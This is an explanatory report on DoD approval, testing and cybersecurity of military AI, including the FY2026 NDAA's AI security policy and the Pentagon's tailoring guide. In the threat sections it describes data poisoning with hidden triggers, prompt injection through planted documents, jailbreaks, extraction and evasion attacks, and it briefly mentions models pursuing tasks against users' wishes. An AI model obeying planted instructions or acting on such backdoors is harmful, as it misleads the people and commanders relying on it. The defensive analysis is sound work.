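# Cybersecurity, evaluation and accountability for military AI systems

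## How military AI systems are approved and monitored

A military AI system uses a trained model to do some of an armed force's work, such as sorting images or suggesting targets. The system includes the model and the hardware, software, data feeds and users around it. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Officials have to approve the system before a force relies on it, and somebody has to keep monitoring it afterwards, because a model that used to work can fail even if nobody has changed it.

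In the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), one official accepts an AI system's cybersecurity risk, testers measure its performance, and a commander decides whether to act on its output. No single official approves the system as a whole. Suppose, for example, that an unarmed surveillance drone takes far more pictures than analysts can look at, so the Army buys a model that moves the pictures most likely to show a missile launcher to the top of the queue.

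### The life of an image sorter

Work on the sorter begins with old drone pictures. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), data owners decide who may use the data, data engineers prepare it, privacy officers check that its use is lawful, and cybersecurity teams protect its storage. People label each picture as showing a launcher or not. The supplier then runs a training algorithm that adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels. The origin of the data matters for security even at this stage, because an enemy who slips in doctored pictures can shape what the model learns.

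The programme office, under a programme manager, handles the purchase and writes the requirements and the contract. The contract largely determines how much the Department of Defense (DoD) can learn about the model. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, test organisations work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, trained parameters and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's results. A programme office that leaves these terms out will have less leverage to get that access later. Federal law also limits the choice of supplier. Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, bars DoD from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional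 Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The sorter next goes through a security check under rules from the Chief Information Officer (CIO), the official responsible for networks and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity team scans the software and the model for known weaknesses. The servers and software that host the sorter need an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision that the system's cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only instead of getting its own ATO, and the results go into the host system's file.

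Testers then find out whether the sorter can sort. The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

- training data, from which the model learns;
- validation data, with which developers tune it;
- test data, which developers and testers share so that they measure the same thing;
- independent test data, which the testers keep from the developers and which has no item in common with the other three.

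The independent test set should include faulty inputs and conditions missing from the training pictures. Without such a set, a supplier could build a model that does well in testing but badly in the field.

Testers also need to interpret scores with care. Say they use 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a launcher. The sorter flags 120 pictures, and 90 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 90/100, or 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all pictures that it classifies correctly, is 99.6%, but a model that never flags anything would score 99%. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warn that technical measures may not reflect operational performance. Even a sorter with good recall may not help the unit, for example, if people who trust the top of the queue stop looking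 at the bottom. So under the manual, testers also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), DoD's lead official for AI, issues guidance and methods for testing AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the test documents of programmes on a special oversight list.

Once the file is complete, the authorizing official, a named person, decides whether to grant the ATO that allows the system to run. If it is granted, a commander's unit starts using the system and monitoring begins. Cybersecurity staff look for intruders and review the security measures at least once a year. Somebody also has to monitor how well the system sorts pictures, because snow, a new camera or a new kind of camouflage can make incoming pictures unlike the training pictures, a change engineers call drift. The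 manual requires the programme manager to set criteria in advance for when to retest the system, and it requires test organisations to support ways of reverting to an earlier version. The Department of Defense guide does not specify how often to check performance or at what score to withdraw a model. It says the CDAO and system owners "likely" need to set those standards.

Some months later the supplier delivers a second version, trained on winter pictures. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new ATO, but the cybersecurity team must scan the model and the authorizing official can require a new decision. The testers also have reason to test the new version, because it may be just as secure but sort desert pictures worse. When the unit retires the sorter, it has to dispose of the weights, data and test results as well as the hardware. For data in the cloud, that means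 destroying the encryption keys.

### Why a model strains ordinary software security

In ordinary software, engineers write rules that other engineers can read. When a program fails, they can usually find and patch a faulty line. Much of security practice therefore consists of listing known flaws, scanning for them and repairing them. These scans still matter for an AI model, because it runs on ordinary software, but they detect only some of its flaws.

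The sorter identifies launchers using patterns learned from its training pictures, and no line of its code describes a launcher. The Department of Defense manual warns that training twice on the same pictures can produce two different models. If nearly every launcher in those pictures stood on sand, the model might have learned to look for sand. Code scans would then find nothing, because the code has no defect, but the sorter would miss launchers in a forest.

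More testing helps, but nobody can test a system on every picture a drone might take. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. Despite its broader title, the operational test manual concentrates on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and excludes generative AI. It therefore covers the sorter but would not cover a language model that wrote a summary of the sorter's finds.

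Retraining a model is harder to check than patching ordinary code. A patch can break things, but engineers can inspect what they changed. Retraining shifts many weights at once and can affect results on images unrelated to the reason for the update. An approval based on one inspection therefore soon becomes outdated. In September 2025 the Department of Defense's CIO introduced the *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, which has five phases from design to operations, to replace the department's existing approach to cybersecurity risk. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, officials want continuous, automated risk management in place of one-time assessments. That is a statement of intent about cybersecurity, and a continuous security scan would not detect recognition errors caused by sand.

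### Four decisions that people run together

An authorization to operate (ATO) means that officials have judged a system secure enough to run. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", according to the Department of Defense guide, although they should consider performance figures when judging the risk. A unit told that the sorter has an ATO therefore cannot conclude that it finds launchers.

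The people who buy and test the model judge whether it performs well enough. Testers report their measurements, and the official in charge of the acquisition decision, DoD's "milestone decision authority", weighs them against the need. For example, a recall of 90% might be excellent for a sorter that backs up human analysts but unacceptable for one that replaces them.

Permission for a particular use depends on law, policy and contract terms. If someone ran the sorter over pictures of an American town, the model would be as secure and accurate as before, but the use would raise questions of surveillance law. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not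 cover the sorter in its original job. If an engineer connected the same model to a munition that selects its own target, the directive would apply, and the design would have to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Suppliers have sometimes added their own limits by contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to require them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

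The remaining decision is operational. If the sorter flags a launcher beside a village, a commander must decide whether to strike it that day, with those people nearby. The commander cannot find the answer in the security file or the test report. The Pentagon says publicly that commanders remain in charge of every decision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, quotes that position and also reports that targeting doctrine revised in April envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. If such systems are introduced, whoever approves their settings will have made part of the operational decision in advance.

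### Who answers for what

Responsibility is the duty to do a task, while accountability is the duty of a named person or office to answer for the result. For example, the data engineer is responsible for sound labels, but if bad labels reach the field, the programme manager has to explain why nobody caught them. One person can hold both duties. Many people can share responsibility for a task, but accountability tends to disappear when it is shared that widely.

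Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and an authorizing official must accept or refuse it in a decision that bears the official's name. Suppose a scan finds a serious flaw in the software that opens image files, and the supplier cannot repair it before deployment. The cybersecurity team cuts the system off from outside networks, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. The official can then refuse the authorization to operate (ATO), or grant it and record the justification in a plan of action and milestones, which is a running list of weaknesses and the dates for fixing them.

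The sorter misses one in ten launchers, according to the test. These misses are also a residual risk, but it is harder to identify who accepts it. The authorizing official is not responsible for performance. The Department of Defense guide leaves performance expectations to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and to individual organisations. Tradewind AI, the site that hosts the toolkit, describes the toolkit's risk guide as recommended practice that does not replace any law or mandatory rule. The White House memorandum holds commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns civil liberties, privacy and the bans on censorship and ideological bias. It does not establish who accepts a known rate of missed launchers. The Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment list for organisations adopting AI, has a section on risk with questions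 about who the authorizing official is and whether there is a plan for monitoring and incidents. A unit could usefully add a question about who accepted the error rate.

### Which documents bind whom

These duties come from documents of very unequal force.

| Document | Who issues it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Binds DoD and the President until Congress changes it | FY2026 NDAA |
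| Presidential memorandum | The President | Directs executive branch officials until a president replaces it | NSPM-11 |
| DoD directive | Normally the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Sets policy and assigns responsibilities across DoD | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons |
| DoD instruction | The head of a senior staff office, such as the CIO | Sets policy within that office's field | Instruction 8510.01, on cybersecurity risk |
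| DoD manual | A senior staff head, a principal deputy or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Lays down procedures for carrying out policy | Manual 5000.101, on testing AI |
| Guide | The office with the expertise | Advises; binds only where it repeats a binding rule | The AI tailoring guide |

The three middle rows follow the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the Pentagon's rules for issuing policy. The officials who may sign an instruction include the CIO and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation but not the CDAO, DoD's lead official for AI, who therefore needs someone else's signature to turn advice into an instruction. The Secretary can also set policy more quickly by memorandum, outside the normal process, and a faster "directive-type memorandum" can cover an urgent matter for up to two years, or longer with an extension.

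Presidential documents carry strong authority inside the government. They remain in effect after the president who signed them leaves office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains, but a successor can revoke them. NSPM-11 replaced an earlier memorandum on the same subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a presidential order that contradicts a statute has no legal effect unless it rests on a power that the Constitution gives to the President alone. NSPM-11 also gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. The memorandum, signed in June 2026, ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon met that deadline.

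Guides mix advice with binding requirements, so readers have to check each sentence to see which it is. DoD organisations may choose how to carry out their cybersecurity duties as long as they follow the underlying instructions, and most of the tailoring guide is advice on doing so. But its statement that every DoD system needs a valid authorization repeats a binding requirement from the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), Instruction 8510.01. The Army could ignore much of the guide's advice about the sorter without breaking any rule, but it could not switch the system on without an authorization.

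## The law requiring a security policy for military AI

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to "develop and implement" a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI, in consultation with other federal agencies. DoD already had its tailoring guide, but most of it is advice. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the policy must cover the cybersecurity "and associated governance" of AI systems and applications, and of the models that DoD uses for national defence.

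Congress took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. It covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. That includes the Army's image sorter, as well as language models and other generative AI, which DoD's manual on operational testing leaves out.

### What the policy must address

The section lists five elements:

- protection against security threats specific to AI, of which the law names seven;
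- cybersecurity measures throughout a system's life cycle;
- adoption of "industry-recognized frameworks" for securing AI;
- standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring;
- training that prepares DoD's workforce to find and reduce weaknesses specific to AI.

Because the policy must cover a system's life cycle, a single inspection before approval would not be enough. For the sorter, security measures would have to extend from storing the old drone pictures to destroying the weights.

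The element on testing and monitoring requires standards that protect the integrity and resilience of AI systems only "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The standards must cover a case where an enemy slips doctored pictures into the training set and the sorter then misses launchers. But if the sorter misses launchers because it has snowed, the Secretary could reasonably argue that section 1512 requires no standard for the problem, since nobody has manipulated the system. A House subcommittee's draft of June 2025, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838—Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery*, called for standards to ensure "the integrity and resilience of such systems", without limiting them to corruption and manipulation.

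The draft would also have required a bill of materials for AI, which is a record of what has gone into a system. It would have applied DoD's rules on software bills of materials to AI "to the extent practicable" and given the CDAO and the CIO 180 days to revise those rules. Section 1512 omits this requirement, which was the only duty in the draft section that fell on named officials below the Secretary. If a supplier discovers that a popular base model is corrupt, DoD needs to know which of its systems contain that model. Without component lists, somebody has to ask every programme office.

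### The policy, the review and their deadlines

The policy was due 180 days after enactment, on 16 June 2026. Section 1512 also requires a "comprehensive review" of how well DoD's existing practices work, with a report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess current security practices, identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI, and compare DoD's policies with industry frameworks. It must examine commercial products that control access to AI or protect it while it runs. It must also recommend improvements and list any new powers, money or legislation that DoD needs.

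The remaining item may be the hardest to complete. The report must assess the risks of "authorized and unauthorized" AI software, including models from companies based or operating in foreign countries of concern. DoD can list the models it has approved, but no one files a record when an officer uses a chatbot without permission. To find out how common that is, DoD would have to look for signs of it on its networks or ask its staff.

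Oddly, the report on gaps was due eleven weeks after the policy meant to close them, so a department that kept to the timetable would have written its policy before it finished the review. The Secretary can revise the policy in light of the findings, but section 1512 does not require it.

It is unclear whether DoD met either deadline. No published policy had been found by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because section 1512 does not require DoD to publish the policy or send it to Congress, and the Secretary can set policy by memorandum. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published in August, three weeks before the report was due, described the report as still owed. It is unclear whether the committees have since received it.

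The CIO, Kirsten Davies, did issue a related document that summer. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Davies approved an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It covers AI tools that help programmers write code. Programmers remain accountable for the code, must treat the AI's output as unverified, and must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. That record resembles the bill of materials that section 1512 lacks, but it covers only AI that generates or tests software. The instruction's rules on coding tools would not protect the image sorter from an attack, so they could be at most part of the policy that section 1512 requires.

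### Attacks on the model before it runs

The law lists seven threats without defining them. Some of the threats overlap. For example, a model that an attacker has tampered with may also reach DoD through its supply chain.

In a *supply chain attack*, the attacker corrupts something DoD gets from somebody else, such as training data, a ready-made model or a software library. One corrupted component can enter many systems, and it comes from a supplier DoD trusts. The risk is greatest while the supplier builds the model and DoD buys it, and it rises again with each update. DoD can protect itself by recording where each component came from, vetting suppliers and testing what they deliver.

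Poisoned training data is one form of this attack. The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts among the risks that the section 1512 policy must address, although the enacted text names neither. The difference probably matters little, because the law introduces its seven threats with "including", which leaves room for others.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If an enemy slipped pictures of launchers with a white stripe into the sorter's training set, all labelled "no launcher", the sorter might learn to ignore striped launchers. It could still do well in testing, because none of the testers' pictures would show a stripe.

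*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model. If so, models with huge training sets would be hard to poison. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they encountered a certain phrase.

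The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. A policy therefore cannot rely on a large training set to dilute poisoned documents. A rule that 99.9% of documents must come from vetted sources would allow 100,000 unvetted documents in a set of 100 million, 400 times as many as the attack needed.

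Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leave one enemy brigade out of its summaries. Even the 13-billion-parameter model was small compared with frontier models. The study also concerned language models, so its numbers do not apply to an image sorter. A real attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data.

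A *model serialization attack* hides malicious code in the file that stores a trained model. Serialization means turning the model into a file for storage or transfer. Some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights, and the computer may run those instructions when somebody opens the file. The attacker can then gain control of that computer, even if the model works perfectly. The attack happens when DoD first loads a model or loads an update. The best protection is a format that can hold only data, but staff can also scan files and open them first on an isolated machine. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, though some appeared to be researchers' demonstrations. This attack is the closest of the seven threats to ordinary malware, so an ordinary security check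 is more likely to catch it than the others.

*Model tampering* means changing the model itself, usually after training, while it is in storage or on its way to a unit. The altered model behaves differently from the one DoD approved but still carries the same approval. The standard protection is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so a unit can compare the hash of its copy with the one recorded at approval. If the supplier also signs the file digitally, the unit can check who it came from. These checks confirm only that the file is the one DoD approved, so a model that was already flawed when approved, such as the sorter that ignores white stripes, would still pass.

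### Attacks through what the model reads

*Prompt injection* works against language models because they take in instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in the material. For example, if a model summarises captured documents, an enemy could plant one containing an instruction to leave out a certain base. What the attacker gains depends on what the system can do. If it can only write summaries, the result is a bad summary, but if it can search databases and send messages, the attacker may get secrets out or trigger actions under a real user's account.

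The attack happens during operation and does not change the model file, so no scan of the file will find it. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters that look for them. System designers can also limit the damage by giving the model access only to the data it needs, keeping it from acting on outside material, and having a person approve any action with serious consequences.

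How well the filters and training perform in tests depends heavily on how hard the testers try to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (October 2025), examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks designed for each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. A month later Anthropic tested its own Claude Opus 4.5 model, working in a web browser, against an attacker program that adapted its attempts. It reported a success rate of about 1% for the attacks and said this was still a meaningful risk. The two results are hard to compare because the models, tasks and attackers all differed, and both predate the current models. But the first is a good reason for DoD to distrust a supplier's figure unless the testers designed their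 attacks for that particular defence.

In a *jailbreak*, a user writes prompts that get around the model's restrictions. The user is the attacker, perhaps an insider or someone with a stolen account, whereas in prompt injection the user may be an innocent victim. The attacker gets an answer or action that the developer or DoD has forbidden. Jailbreaks, too, happen during operation, although testers can look for them beforehand. Protections include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and logging each user's requests.

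In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on a model using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing. A military system can also protect documents without relying on the model's behaviour. If the system never gives the model a document that the user has no clearance to read, no jailbreak can get that document out.

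The law's list of threats omits a familiar attack called evasion, such as painting or covering a launcher so that an image model fails to recognise it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, treats evasion as a main class of attack on models that classify things. Two of the seven listed threats, prompt injection and jailbreaks, chiefly concern language models. A policy that covered only the seven would protect a language model better than an image model, for which evasion is the most obvious threat. The Secretary can add evasion to the policy because the law introduces its list with the word "including".

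### Attacks that take information out

*Data leakage* lets an attacker obtain secrets without breaking into the database that holds them. Models sometimes memorise parts of their data during training, and a user may later be able to get them to repeat those parts. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data, word for word (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). DoD can keep secrets out of the training data, or treat a model trained on secrets as secret itself and restrict who may query it.

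Sensitive information can also leak without an attacker, when an employee pastes it into an outside chatbot and the company that runs the chatbot keeps a copy. The CIO's August instruction bars software teams from putting non-public DoD information into generative AI tools unless the tool runs on DoD's information systems and DoD has approved it for its staff. MeriTalk reports that suppliers of approved services must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside DoD.

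In *model extraction*, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build an imitation or work out some of the weights. With a good imitation, an enemy of the sorter's owners could privately test camouflage patterns until the copy stopped flagging the launcher, then paint the real one. The attack takes place during operation, wherever outsiders or insiders can query the model. Limits on the number of queries, monitoring for unusual patterns of queries and less detailed outputs all make it harder.

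In the best-known measurement, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues used queries costing less than $20 to recover one full layer of weights from two older OpenAI models. One layer is far from a working copy. An enemy who captured a drone with the whole model on board would not need any queries, so a model in the field also needs encryption and physical protection, whether or not DoD counts such theft as "extraction".

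### What the industry frameworks supply

Section 1512 requires the Secretary to adopt "industry-recognized frameworks" but does not name any. Three likely candidates, which serve quite different purposes, come from NIST and from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary method for organising decisions about risk. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the sorter, governing would mean deciding who may approve or withdraw it. Mapping would mean recording who uses it, where, and what follows from a missed launcher or a false alarm. Measuring covers the tests, and managing means acting on the results, for example by retraining the model or taking it out of service. The framework sets no minimum scores, so an office that followed all of it would still have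 to decide whether 90% recall is enough.

NIST's control overlays are closer to a checklist. A security control is a safeguard, such as a rule that only certain people can change a file. NIST publishes a large catalogue of controls for federal systems, and an overlay selects from the catalogue and adapts the selected controls to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI such as the sorter, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An agent here is a system in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers. Overlays suit DoD well because its cybersecurity staff already work with controls. Their weakness is that an office can apply every control and still have a model with a backdoor.

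MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each aim, along with case studies and countermeasures. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, can use ATLAS to plan its work and check which techniques it has not yet tried. Because ATLAS lists only known techniques, testing a system against every entry does not prove that the system is safe.

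The National Security Agency may also provide advice. Section 6601 of the same Act directs the agency to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such guidance is closer to DoD's problem than general advice for companies.

DoD will have plenty of guidance to draw on. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, compared 52 guidance documents containing 7,741 recommendations. The centre's researchers found that the documents overlap and sometimes conflict, and they condensed the recommendations to 258. They also criticise the documents for setting high-level goals without enough detail on how to meet them, and for giving the same advice to very different organisations. A Secretary ordered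 to "adopt" frameworks therefore still has to choose among them, resolve the conflicts and work out how a control designed for an office network should work on a drone that may lose its connection for hours.

### Training the workforce

Section 1512 of the Act requires the policy to cover training on weaknesses specific to AI. Section 1515 also covers training, but it is narrower and assigns responsibility more clearly. The Secretary, "acting through" the CIO, must revise the mandatory cybersecurity training for members of the armed forces and civilian employees to include the challenges that AI poses, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The deadline is 18 December 2026, one year after enactment. The House subcommittee's draft would have required the CIO to brief Congress on progress every 90 days, but section 1515 contains no such requirement, so Congress has less chance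 to notice a delay before the deadline.

In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon CIO's office, described a separate plan to make AI "a fundamental requirement in training" for all of the department's cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). DoD has 79 defined cybersecurity roles, up from 76 a year earlier. It is 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, so many of the people who should take the new training have not been hired yet.

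Gorak did not specify what the specialists will learn. Gorak said DoD wants to hire by putting candidates on a cyber range, a practice network, with a strict time limit and encouraging them to use AI to finish. That tests whether candidates can work with AI, which is a different skill from finding and fixing weaknesses in AI, as section 1512 calls for. An analyst who is quick with a coding assistant may never have heard of a serialization attack. Most soldiers and civilians need simpler instruction from the section 1515 training, such as which chatbots they may use and whom to tell when a model behaves strangely.

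### What the law leaves open

Section 1512 gives every duty to "the Secretary of Defense". The Secretary will delegate the work, but the section does not say to whom. The CIO is an obvious choice because that office runs cybersecurity and can sign an instruction. But the policy must also set standards for testing and governance, and the CDAO and the test offices can claim responsibility for those. Section 1533 of the same Act also creates a team to set standards for assessing models. If the policy is late or poor, each of these offices can blame another. Congress could have avoided this by naming one official, as it did in section 1515.

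The law also sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed before DoD must fix or withdraw a system, although it requires "standards" for testing. Congress had some reason not to put a limit in the statute, because the number would be hard to change and a weapon needs a stricter limit than a tool that drafts emails. But it could have required the Secretary to set limits for each kind of use.

A useful pass mark for security tests would state how many attempts the attacker gets and how skilled the attacker is, as well as the permitted success rate. Suppose DoD accepted any system that stops 99% of prompt injection attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

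Section 1512 also sets no penalty for a missed deadline or a weak policy. The committees can ask questions and hold hearings, but no money depends on the answers. By contrast, section 1509 of the same Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, limits funds for a programme that links the forces' command networks until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Officials also have strong reasons to hurry. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Courtney, a Navy officer, compares the Act's security requirements with a January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that DoD adopt AI at wartime speed. A programme manager who has to choose between the two has reason to favour the memorandum, because it came from the head of the department.

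All seven named threats involve an attacker, but a model can also do damage without one, for example by pursuing its task in a way that its users never wanted. Section 224 of the Act allows the Secretary to set up research institutes on AI for national security. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), a commentary by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that these institutes examine threats from "misaligned behavior" along with other dangers. The Secretary could also include the problem in the section 1512 policy, but the text does not require it.

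Members of Congress have proposed to fill some of these gaps. A House subcommittee's proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* include a programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD, and a review of cybersecurity roles to "establish clear accountability". On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on the "secure and accountable use" of AI by DoD. The FY2027 defence law was still unfinished after the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future "uncertain and politically complicated".

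## The Pentagon's guide to authorizing AI systems

DoD's cybersecurity staff already had detailed advice on AI and did not have to wait for the policy that section 1512 requires. The CIO's office issued the first version of the Department of Defense tailoring guide in July 2024 and the second on 14 July 2025. The guide adapts, or tailors, DoD's general cybersecurity process, the Risk Management Framework, to AI systems. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system and monitor it. The guide covers every AI system that DoD operates or that a contractor operates on its behalf. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, but organisations should bring it into the yearly review of each system's controls.

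### From security needs to controls

Staff begin by deciding how much protection the system needs. They rate the harm that would follow if outsiders saw the information (confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity) and if users could not get it in time (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high. For the Army's image sorter, integrity might deserve a high rating, because an enemy who altered the outputs could hide a launcher. Availability might need only a moderate rating if analysts could go through the pictures by hand for a day, but a sorter that fed warnings to an air defence battery would need a high one.

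The right rating can change once the system is running. Ten thousand unremarkable pictures may together reveal which roads the drones watch, so a summary of them may be more sensitive than any single picture. The Department of Defense guide recommends that system owners examine the outputs at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorization. The authorizing official decides whether to change the rating.

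DoD organisations use the ratings to choose a set of controls, which must come from a catalogue written for national security systems even if their own system is not one. The guide's appendix suggests which controls matter most for AI, with one column for the infrastructure and another for the model. For example, it lists checking where a component came from under the model and controlling physical access under the infrastructure. A rule that two people must approve a change appears under both. The controls for models are the main addition in version 2. The threats in the appendix come from MITRE ATLAS and include evasion, which section 1512 omits from its list.

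The table for development lists about 200 controls and sub-controls, while the one for monitoring lists five, although the table for systems in use repeats some of those. Some entries are a poor fit for models. For example, the tables apply a limit on failed log-in attempts to models as well as servers, but a file of weights has no log-in screen. The team would have to apply the limit to whatever program gives people access to the model.

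Organisations may leave out controls that do not suit their system, but they may not skip steps of the framework or accept risks they cannot manage. They must record each departure in the system's security plan, where the authorizing official can see it. They can also count protection that the model gets from its host, a practice security staff call inheritance. For example, a server that encrypts its disks protects the model stored on them.

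### Protecting the data and the training servers

The servers used to train a model also need authorization. An attacker who breaks into them can poison the data or alter the model before anyone tests it. The Department of Defense guide recommends that the team start a data security plan before the purchase, record where the data came from and limit access to the people and programs that need it. Staff should also monitor the training run to confirm that the model is learning from the right data. Finished models should go into a secure catalogue, where other teams can find them and adapt them to new tasks.

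The guide names seven roles as essential to security during model development:

1. Data scientists or data engineers obtain and prepare the data, protect sensitive material and remove people's identities where necessary.
2. Privacy officers or privacy teams check that the project follows DoD's rules on privacy and on the origin of data.
3. Cybersecurity teams assess how well the project protects its data and models in storage, in transit and in use.
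4. Project, data and system owners set access rules, grant permissions and oversee the use of their data.
5. AI teams, who design and build the model, follow security practices and consider the risks in its outputs.
6. Legal teams advise on contracts, data sharing and liability.
7. End users and data subjects obey the law and DoD policy when they collect and use data and models.

The last entry, data subjects, is odd because these are the people whom the data describe. A truck driver in a drone picture, for example, can do nothing to protect the model. The list also has no independent tester. The team checks its own model, and the guide leaves formal test plans to "appropriate personnel". The guide requires the team to ensure that performance stays "within accepted parameters", but it doesn't make any of the seven roles responsible for accepting those parameters.

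### Testing and retesting

Each round of testing includes scans of the infrastructure and, where relevant, of the application through which people use the model. If a scan finds a high or critical flaw, system administrators fix it, and data scientists then retest the model because a repair to the surrounding software can change what the model does. For example, administrators might replace an unsafe library that shrinks drone pictures before the sorter processes them. If the new library shrinks them slightly differently, the sorter may miss launchers it used to find, even though its weights have not changed.

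The authorization file includes the test results and a software bill of materials. The bill of materials would help DoD find every system that contains the unsafe library, but it might not identify the sorter's base model. DoD also needs records of the model's source and training to identify the base model, and the Department of Defense guide recommends including these records in the file when a model is added to an authorized system.

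### Why only the host gets an ATO

Under the guide, an ATO covers the "infrastructure layer", meaning the servers, storage, networks and services that host a model. The model itself needs only the lighter Assess Only process. A model is a file that cannot run or connect to a network until something hosts it, so many of the risks that an ATO covers arise in the host.

In the Department of Defense guide's example, one group secures the infrastructure while another develops and assesses the model. A security control assessor reviews the combined file before it goes to the authorizing official. The same division of work applies in a data centre, a commercial cloud, a weapon or a small device in the field. If the small device has itself gone through Assess Only, its evidence and the model's both belong in the larger system's file. A sorter aboard a drone might therefore run under a ground station's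 ATO.

This saves work, because DoD can put one model into ten systems without authorizing the model ten times. But it also means that knowing a model is "approved" is of little use without knowing which system hosts it, because a language model that is safe on an isolated server may be dangerous on one that can send messages.

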